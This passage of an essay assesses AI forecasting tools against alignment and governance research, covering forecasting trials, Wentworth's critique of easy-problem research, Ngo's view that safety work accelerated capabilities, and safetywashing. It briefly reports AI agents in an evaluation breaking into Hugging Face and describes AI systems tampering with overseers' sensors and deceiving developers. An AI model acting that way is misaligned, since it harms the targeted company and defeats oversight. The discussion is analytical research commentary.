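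Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system did about as well as the market, and its written reasons show that it leaned heavily on market prices. Superforecasters beat the market, for example by holding at 100% for a rate cut in September 2025 while the market stayed in the low 90s. The Fed decides rates about eight times a year, so the test covers roughly a dozen decisions. A few correct calls like this are weak evidence of better judgment, because moving from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score by only 0.0064 if the Fed cuts rates and worsens it by about 0.15 if it doesn't.

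An AI system that only matches human experts is still much cheaper. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes about ten minutes. A small regulator that would never have hired a panel of forecasters can now ask fifty questions in an afternoon. Lower cost is probably the strongest argument for the tools that the accuracy results support, but the benefit depends on what the regulator does with the answers.

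### Do people forecast better with an AI assistant?

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered trial with 991 people recruited online. Each answered six questions about the future and could consult an AI assistant. One group's assistant followed the methods of superforecasters, such as breaking a question into parts and checking its own reasoning for errors. A second group's assistant was told to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened. The control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions.

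Both groups with the stronger model were 24–28% more accurate than the control group. In the planned analysis, the deliberately bad assistant helped about as much as the good one. Without one unusual question that distorted the results, the good assistant's advantage over the control was 41% and the bad one's was 29%. The researchers removed that question after seeing the data, so the gap between the two assistants is less certain than the overall gain.

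The trial is good evidence that people revise their beliefs after talking to an AI model and that the revisions tend to be improvements, but it doesn't show why. Participants may have copied the model's numbers, learned facts they didn't have, or thought longer about each question. If an assistant with bad instructions helps nearly as much as one with good instructions, a donor who pays to refine the advice may be improving the part that matters least. The control group also had an AI model, so the trial doesn't show how much better the assisted forecasters were than people without one.

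Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, put 78 adults from Berkeley into teams of three and had them forecast live questions from Polymarket. Some teams worked without AI, and others had one of four AI models. Each person entered their own forecast. Afterwards, Ming sorted the people with AI by how they had used it. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

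| Who forecast | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket's price | – | 3.5 |
| People who argued back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| The four AI models alone | – | 5.5 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Anyone who always said 50% | – | 25 |
| People who used the AI to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |

The nine who did best came close to the market. But the average score for everyone who had an AI model, weighting the three groups by size, was about 13.5, slightly better than people without one and far worse than the models working alone. Even the people who mostly adopted the AI's answer did worse than the weakest of the four models, which scored 7.1.

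Ming presents this as a pilot, and the results are tentative. She grouped people after the event by how they had worked, so the best group may have contained the best forecasters. Teammates worked together, so nine people could represent as few as three teams. She also excluded one participant for a negative Brier score, which is impossible and suggests a mistake in the data. The worst group's true average could plausibly be from about 21 to 43.

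Her finding on traits is still worth testing in a larger study. Without AI, people who scored higher on intelligence tests forecast better. With AI, intelligence made no visible difference, but people who were better at seeing others' points of view forecast better. If that holds up, the same tool could improve one minister's judgment and leave an equally clever minister's unchanged.

The pilot is also relevant to the Founders Pledge staff member's argument that forecasting is valuable for the habits it teaches. Ming gave 30 other people a small AI model that asked them questions instead of giving answers. In this group, 30% argued back and forth with the AI, compared with 21% in the main group, but chance could easily produce that difference with samples of this size. People who would otherwise have copied an answer dropped to the accuracy of people without AI. Participants rated their satisfaction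 at about 1 to 2 out of 10. A tool that makes officials think for themselves may be better for them but still fail because they stop using it.

*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) reports on prediction markets that combined people with AI traders to estimate whether published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. In most fields, these markets did as well as or better than AI-only markets. In some fields, however, people did best on their own. In one of those, their average error was 0.378, on a scale where always saying 50% would give 0.5.

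### Beliefs about AI risk

The trials above used everyday questions about politics and economics, but the people who fund these tools mostly want better beliefs about AI. Both human and AI forecasters have done unusually badly on that subject. As an example, Astral Codex Ten cites forecasters' estimate in the summer of 2026 that AI had only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) that year.

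Some experts don't think this reveals a special weakness. Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, and because AI abilities advance together, a string of misses may be one miss counted several times. Others suspect that the usual method fails for AI. Good forecasters start from how often something has happened in the past and adjust a little, which goes wrong when a technology improves along a steep trend. FRI's researchers told the blogger that asking an AI forecaster to assume fast AI progress doesn't fix this, because the system raises all its estimates about AI without working out the consequences.

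One case does show forecasters changing their beliefs about a catastrophic risk. Active Site, a research group, ran a randomised trial of how much access to AI models improves people's skill in a biology laboratory. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the result more accurately than specialists did. After learning the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also said they would expect that chance to double if a later trial found that AI made people five times as successful in the laboratory.

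A government could use the last estimate because it gives officials a result to watch for and an indication of how worried to be if it appears. But the new evidence came from a laboratory trial and the forecasters were people, so the case does little to support AI forecasting tools. The forecasters' estimates also moved closer together after they saw the result and each other's forecasts, but they may have learned something or just copied one another. The question about the outbreak they were estimating is still unresolved.

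Officials may also misread an accurate forecast. *How Do Policymakers Update*, which studies how policymakers respond to research evidence without any AI tool, describes asymmetric optimism (giving more weight to good news than to bad) and a tendency to ignore how uncertain a result is. Suppose a minister thinks an AI accident has a 10% chance. A forecast of 2% moves her three-quarters of the way, to 4%, but a forecast of 18% moves her only a quarter of the way, to 12%. If the two forecasts are equally common, they average 10%, but her beliefs after reading them average 8%. Unbiased forecasts have made her too optimistic, and a more accurate tool wouldn't correct that.

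### From a forecast to a decision

Someone making a decision usually needs to know what will happen if she acts and what will happen if she doesn't. Most accuracy tests don't cover this. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that its developers thought might soon lead to superhuman forecasting, but it covers only questions of the form "will this happen by that date?". The developers say that conditional questions, such as how popular a president will be if there is a recession, would take significant further work. About a year before November 2026, FRI found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten reports that experts expect steady improvement but still rate the systems below top superforecasters on these questions. FRI was preparing a better test.

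Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose governments are more likely to pass a safety rule after seeing warning signs, and the rule always halves the risk of an accident.

| Situation | How common | Chance that the rule passes | Accident risk with the rule | Accident risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | 50% | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| No warning signs | 50% | 20% | 2% | 4% |

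Even accurate forecasts can mislead someone who needs to know what a policy causes. Suppose the accident rate is 8.4% among governments that pass a rule and 7.2% among those that don't. A perfect forecaster asked about each case would give those figures, and a minister who compared them would reject the rule even if it would halve her risk.

She can avoid the mistake by asking separately about governments that have seen warning signs and those that haven't. Real decisions involve many such factors, and ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations. No human panel would work through them all, but an AI system could do so easily, which is an advantage over human forecasters. At least one company tries something similar, though the Astral Codex Ten post says there are no studies of how well it works. FRI is testing the idea with a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, because researchers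 can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

Betting is the clearest case in which AI forecasts have led to better decisions. FutureSearch bets when its system's forecasts differ from prediction market prices, and its $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi grew by 6% between June and early September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but that is one of the best results in the market's history, and people hear about the winners among many who try. When Astral Codex Ten asked whether he could do it again, he said no, because his system had already taken most of the easy profits.

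A trader can act on a forecast within minutes, soon learns whether it was right, and keeps the profit. It isn't surprising that hedge funds have been the quickest to buy, as a founder of Preseen told reporters for Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. A regulator may need a year to act, may never learn whether the forecast was right, and gains nothing personally if it was. Success in trading shows that the forecasts contain information worth acting on, but it gives little reason to expect that regulators will act on them.

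Mantic, a British start-up, offers the nearest public examples outside finance. Its co-founder says it gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its industry and has worked for the British government. These are a seller's claims about its own customers, but they are enough to show that some organisations will pay for AI forecasts, whereas human forecasters often struggled to find buyers. They don't show whether the company lobbied differently or the government chose a different policy. FRI's account of its influence on AI companies' policies has the same gap, and it concerns human forecasters.

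*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) suggests that working out how to use accurate forecasts may be harder than making them. The writer, a forecaster who works with Preseen, has good reason to emphasise accuracy instead, since his partners sell it.

### Would a young and useful field look any different?

There is plenty of evidence about the accuracy of AI forecasting but very little about its effect on decisions or catastrophes. That is what we would expect if people chose this work because it is easy to measure, as critics suspect. We would also expect it if the tools were useful but new. AI systems only matched top forecasters in 2026, so hardly anyone has had time to make an important decision with one, let alone see how it turned out.

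Decisions are also much harder to study than forecasts. A forecasting tournament can settle hundreds of questions in a season. Raising the share of decisions that turn out well from 50% to 55% would be a large benefit for such an inexpensive tool, but by the usual statistical standards, a trial would need roughly 1,600 decisions with the tool and 1,600 without it to detect the difference. No government makes that many important decisions about AI. No trial of any size could measure a tool's effect on the risk of catastrophe itself.

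The longer tools go without good evidence that they improve decisions, the more likely it is that they are useless. Suppose there is a 95% chance of seeing no such evidence if the tools are useless, while for useful tools the chance might be 85% after one year but only 40% after five. Someone who started at 50% should then put the chance that the tools are useless at about 53% after one year and 70% after five. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the same lack of evidence is a stronger reason to doubt human forecasting, which researchers have promoted to governments for over a decade, than AI forecasting.

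The tools' newness is a weaker excuse for not knowing whether they change decisions at all, because that can be tested without waiting to see how the decisions turn out. A grantmaker could write down a provisional verdict on each application, read an AI forecast of the project's chances, and then record a final verdict. If the forecast changed one verdict in twenty, 200 applications would produce about ten changes, enough to put the true rate between roughly 2% and 9%. The grantmaker might cling to a verdict already written down, so the study would probably underestimate the effect. Independent reviewers could then compare the changed verdicts with the originals without knowing which was which.

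AI safety funders are well placed to run this study because they make hundreds of grants a year, and Astral Codex Ten predicts that forecasts will persuade people in the movement much more easily than politicians. A company that sells AI forecasts could also run it with a willing customer in a few months, for less than it costs to develop a new version of its system.

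## Are alignment and governance open to the same charge?

Calling reasoning tools a "comfortable substitute" implies that work on alignment and governance is less comfortable. If people also drift into those fields because the work is pleasant and shows results, comfort doesn't set the toolmakers apart. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, bluntly claimed in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most researchers and activists in AI safety are searching under the streetlight. He had hoped that the field would settle on common methods and then speed up. By December 2024 he had given up that hope, because the agendas that spread best were the ones that tackle easy problems, whether or not humanity's survival depends on solving them.

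Wentworth did not defend this claim in the post. He referred readers to earlier essays against particular agendas, and apologised for speculating about his colleagues' thinking. He did explain how a field could end up like this, and the explanation is useful even if he exaggerates how far things have gone.

### How a field drifts towards easy problems

Wentworth's main explanation works even if nobody is lazy. He imagines Alice and Bob, two new graduates who each spend a few months on an alignment problem. Alice works on getting a model to report what it knows (eliciting latent knowledge). She learns why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges them. He gets some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, even though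 it is very hard to measure how much he has done for humanity's survival.

Over a few years, this fills a field with people like Bob. If fifty newcomers start on each kind of problem, and each year half of those on hard problems give up but only a tenth of those on easy ones do, then after three years about six people are still working on hard problems and 36 on easy ones. Wentworth grants that the easy problems might be the right ones, but argues that the field would concentrate on them whether or not they were.

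AI companies can filter ideas in the same way. In another of his invented stories, a chief executive who wants to win the race to advanced AI meets two clever safety researchers. One thinks alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing, while the other's views, on a generous reading, sometimes allow it. The executive makes the second researcher's view official policy, in a version even more favorable to racing. Whether he is cynical or fooling himself, the company races. This filter could affect much of the field, since one critic estimates that the leading companies employ more than half of its talent.

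Selection doesn't explain why individual newcomers also lean towards easy problems, so Wentworth adds a model he calls "flinching away". Carol, like Alice, starts by working on eliciting latent knowledge. She notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors its overseers rely on. In the extreme case, nobody would ever see a problem, so nobody could correct it or train the system to behave differently. She briefly wonders whether a solution could work without accurate sensors, can't see where to start, and goes back to something easier.

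Her reasons come afterwards. She may say the problem is impossible without a simplifying assumption, or that her work will help align near-term systems, which can then solve the rest. If someone argues her out of one excuse, she will find another. Most often, Wentworth thinks, she never asks whether the easier problem leads anywhere, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

He doesn't apply this to reasoning tools, but it extends easily to them. The founder of a forecasting company may wonder how to make a minister act on an unwelcome forecast, see nowhere to start, and go back to improving the forecasts.

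He proposes recruiting people who can see how to approach the hard problems, which he thinks takes roughly the technical skill of a physicist a few years past a doctorate. He blames effective altruism student clubs for supplying fairly ordinary science and engineering undergraduates instead.

### What his critics replied

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, sympathised with much of this but thought it proved too little, because a field with a lot of poor work can still contain good work. He compared alignment with research that makes AI more capable. He said that at least nine in ten papers at a big machine-learning conference contribute nothing to general AI, and that many chase easy problems in the way Wentworth describes, yet the field has moved alarmingly fast. Neural networks produced most of that progress, though some language researchers had long dismissed them as shallow pattern-matchers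 that avoided the real problem of meaning.

Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is poor, but said that in alignment the poor work is also the most popular. Gao answered that this had been true of AI in general. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model, and almost nobody noticed the paper showing how performance improves with scale.

The two agreed about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Wentworth thought it might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as he expects. Gao then listed four more promising lines of research, including training models to misbehave in order to study how deception arises. Wentworth called all four basically useless for aligning systems much smarter than people, though he said they had some value as publicity and later made a partial exception for one.

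Other critics disputed the flinching model. One doubted that flinching happens, because people in the field win respect for pointing out new difficulties. Another, who thought much of the popular research was doomed, said that researchers are often receptive when someone reads their paper and discusses the situations in which their work would fail, and that some will even change direction. This commenter complained that Wentworth's camp repeats its general objection instead of having these discussions.

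Wentworth has since written a detailed critique of one agenda, AI control, which looks for ways to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to deceive their developers. He expected almost nobody to do anything useful as a result, which is what should happen if researchers, like Carol, always find another excuse. But if detailed criticism often changes people's minds, they chose their problems for reasons they could state and revise, and Wentworth is wrong about how they think. So far both sides have offered only anecdotes.

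Easy problems also give feedback. Adam Shai, who disagrees with much of the mainstream approach, wrote that trying an idea on a real system is one of the main ways to find out that a beautiful idea is wrong. This weakens the analogy with the drunk, who learns nothing about the park by searching under the lamp. A researcher who studies small failures in today's models may learn something about larger failures in later ones. Wentworth judges a piece of work by whether it will still matter once people have solved the rest of the problem and several other things have changed unpredictably. Training long-range forecasters on short-range questions raises a similar doubt.

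Later reviewers of *The Field of AI Alignment* were still divided. One argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correctly prioritising tractable problems, and that he got checkable facts wrong, such as the technical background of people in the MATS programme. Another objected to "armchair psychologizing" about opponents. A third admired the flinching model but thought that people with good research taste can do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming at the whole problem.

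The theorists Wentworth prefers may have their own comforts, since someone can work on the deepest version of the problem mainly for pleasure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, worked for years on the mathematics of goal-directed systems, known as agent foundations. In a comment on *The Field of AI Alignment*, a researcher whom MIRI once supported credited it with important progress but also described an echo chamber that, out of hubris, paid too little attention to earlier research. An early contributor to agent foundations called it an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy with little connection to the AI systems that companies are now building.

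A better argument for theory is that few people do it. One researcher accepted that practical alignment work is valuable but thought an additional person would achieve much more in theory, where fewer people work. Proponents of reasoning tools make the same argument when they call their own area neglected.

### What 2025 and 2026 add

According to Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, including compliance with their developers' written rules, but this improvement has not kept pace with the higher stakes. These are one blogger's intuitions, hence the "fake" graphs of the title. In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), another writer estimates that the field is 10–20% of the way to a solution. That writer has become more hopeful over the past five years, largely because of how language models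 work and what researchers have learned about aligning them, but still doubts that the field will finish in time.

Incidents support the doubts. In July 2026, practical alignment work did not prevent OpenAI agents in a security evaluation from breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack.

This record is evidence that the easy work achieved something, since better compliance with rules improves systems that people use. It is weaker evidence about Wentworth's claim, which concerns systems much smarter than people. The measurements so far come from systems that humans can at least partly check, and a method that works on those systems could fail when humans can no longer check the results.

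### Did safety research speed up the race?

Some alignment researchers face a worse accusation than choosing easy problems. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo argues that they played a major part in making AI more powerful. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, includes himself in the criticism.

His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Its pioneers described it as a first step towards supervising systems more capable than people. The method also made language models far more useful. OpenAI's raters preferred answers from a small model trained this way to those from a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. When a critic suggested that the small model might have learned to please those particular raters, Ngo conceded that the true advantage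 could be much smaller.

Another OpenAI team taught a model to browse the web, partly on the theory that being able to look things up would make it more honest. Ngo understands that ChatGPT reused much of that project's code, and ChatGPT's launch brought many billions of dollars into AI. Today's research-synthesis tools closely resemble a model that searches the web to answer questions, so their builders have reason to worry about accelerating AI too.

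Some of these researchers justified speeding up AI progress by pointing to an "overhang", which is unused potential that could later cause a sudden jump. They thought that using it up early would make progress slower when AI became dangerous. Ngo replies that people made this argument for one ingredient of AI after another, until almost nothing was left to slow progress down later.

A commenter thought he had misread the argument, which is about how long AI stays at each level of ability. Suppose that, without the extra push, AI would reach a nearly dangerous level in 2030 and stay there for six months before becoming dangerous. With the push, it reaches that level in 2028 and stays there for a year. Safety researchers gain six months with the systems that matter most but lose two years of preparation before those systems arrive. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much researchers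 can learn from weaker systems, and the two sides disagree about that.

Ngo is confident that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals shouldn't have great power, though he doesn't claim to know that the acceleration was bad for the world. He suspects that many of these people found arguments for whatever brought money, prestige and closeness to power, and says such motives were a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

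Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight, replied to Ngo that he would have made the same choices as the people Ngo criticizes, so if those choices had made things worse, he should change his own. But he thought Ngo had assumed that the benefits were close to zero. He argued that progress on alignment is bound to make AI products more valuable, because many of the faults that customers notice are alignment faults. He also thought the present could be much worse, since today's systems mostly don't cause the havoc they could, reason in text that people can monitor, and can help with tasks whose results are hard to check. Ngo attributed most of the good news to luck, and doubted that anyone could reliably work out what would have happened otherwise.

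He would like the community to treat arguments that rest on such counterfactuals as rationalisation unless the person making them has shown a lot of integrity. A commenter thought this would rule out too many good strategies. It would rule out much of the case for reasoning tools, which depends on claims about what a minister would have decided without the forecast.

The overlap between alignment and capabilities work may come from the subject more than from anyone's motives. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that most research that helps people point AI at a goal probably also helps them make it more capable. If so, even a researcher with no interest in prestige would have sped up AI progress. Ngo thinks the pattern continues, and *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026) reproduces his list of current strategies that may repeat old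 mistakes. The list includes building AI systems to automate alignment research.

A 2024 paper on "safetywashing" measured part of the overlap. According to a team member's comment under Ngo's post, about half of the safety benchmarks they tested were highly correlated with models' general capabilities, including benchmarks for how well a model matches human preferences. At a correlation of 0.9, for example, general ability would account for 81% of the variation in safety scores, and a company could present a more capable model as a safer one. The team recommended that people who propose safety benchmarks report this correlation. The result predates the models of 2025 and 2026.

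The same check would be useful for forecasting tools. If their accuracy mostly follows the general ability of the model underneath, a better Brier score is weak evidence that the builders have advanced judgment ahead of more dangerous abilities.

People who hold back from advancing AI capabilities get little recognition. Jan Kulveit, who works with a research group in Prague, recalled that in early 2023 his colleagues saw several ways to make language models more capable but neither published nor pursued them. The group had trouble keeping staff and raising money, though its funding has grown since 2026. He thinks the group might have become larger, richer and better known if it had pursued the ideas. Nobody can check that, but it fits Wentworth's selection model, with restraint in place of a hard problem.

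### Reports or campaigns?

The charge against governance research is that people write reports when they should be campaigning. A commenter on Ngo's post asked what governance teams at AI companies do beyond producing "doorstoppers", and quoted someone else's remark that "the current bottleneck is political will, not research". On this view, stopping a reckless company or reaching a deal with China takes political will, which the companies' teams can't supply. This resembles the earlier complaint that the *AI 2027* team wrote too much and met too few policymakers.

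One reply defended the teams weakly, saying it was less obvious that they had sped up AI. Another commenter remembered Ngo working on governance at OpenAI. Ngo said that almost all the value of his time there came from learning to deal with adversarial behaviour, and that most of the alignment people there became worse at dealing with it.

Whether another report or another campaign does more good depends on what is already in place. Suppose a good law requires both a government willing to act and a workable proposal, with a 5% chance of the first and a 50% chance of the second. If the two are independent, the chance of the law is 2.5%. A campaigner who raises the chance of a willing government to 6% adds half a percentage point to the chance of the law, and so does a researcher who raises the chance of a workable proposal to 60%.

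If there is already a 90% chance that a good proposal is ready, the campaigner adds 0.9 points, while a researcher who raises that chance to 91% adds only 0.05. But if an accident raises the chance of a willing government to 40%, a researcher who has raised the chance of a ready proposal from 50% to 60% adds four points. One commenter expected incidents like the attack on Hugging Face to make politicians and chief executives take notice. So political will is the bottleneck only while it is scarce and good proposals are plentiful.

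Campaigning could also do harm. The researcher Carl Shulman has argued that pausing AI development too early could use up the willingness to pause later, when it would matter more. Ngo is sceptical of this objection, and thinks campaigners for a pause show courage that the rest of the field lacks. But he doubts that they think clearly enough about politics to avoid policies that would concentrate power. He also lists trying to make the US government take advanced AI much more seriously among the strategies that may repeat old mistakes. Some governance work may even speed up AI directly, as he suggests safety advocates in Washington may have done by working on visas for AI researchers.

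Activism can be agreeable to the person doing it even when it involves hardship. A co-leader of PauseAI's German branch wrote that they had quit their job and had almost no money. They couldn't imagine swapping places with friends in well-paid work, and felt that the friends were the ones making a sacrifice. They also admitted to enjoying the thought that people like Ngo might find what they were doing cool. This is one person's account, but it shows why observers can't infer someone's motive from how hard their life looks.

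### What is left of the comparison

Critics can also benefit from the positions they take. One commenter pointed out that Ngo's contrarian posts had won him status and approval, probably more than he had at OpenAI, so he might also be following his incentives. If comfort is a reason to suspect forecasters, the same suspicion applies to nearly everyone in the argument.

If Wentworth persuades a donor that people gather wherever results come easily, she should give much less weight to a field's size when judging its value, including the large number of people working on alignment. Like the donor whose friend enjoyed the leaderboard, she then has one less reason to favour a large field, but no evidence against it.

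This helps toolmakers less than they might hope, because an alignment researcher's bad reasons for choosing a project don't make an official any more likely to read a forecast. An engineer choosing between the fields still has to compare particular jobs. A job with "alignment" in its title that involves making a company's chatbot more helpful may do less for safety than building a forecasting tool that a regulator has asked for, and on Ngo's account such a job may do harm. But joining one of the few teams that can detect deception inside a model may do far more than starting another general forecasting platform. Before accepting a job, she could ask an alignment team whether its method would still work on a system that its overseers can't check, or ask a tools team to introduce her to someone who has changed a decision because of its product.
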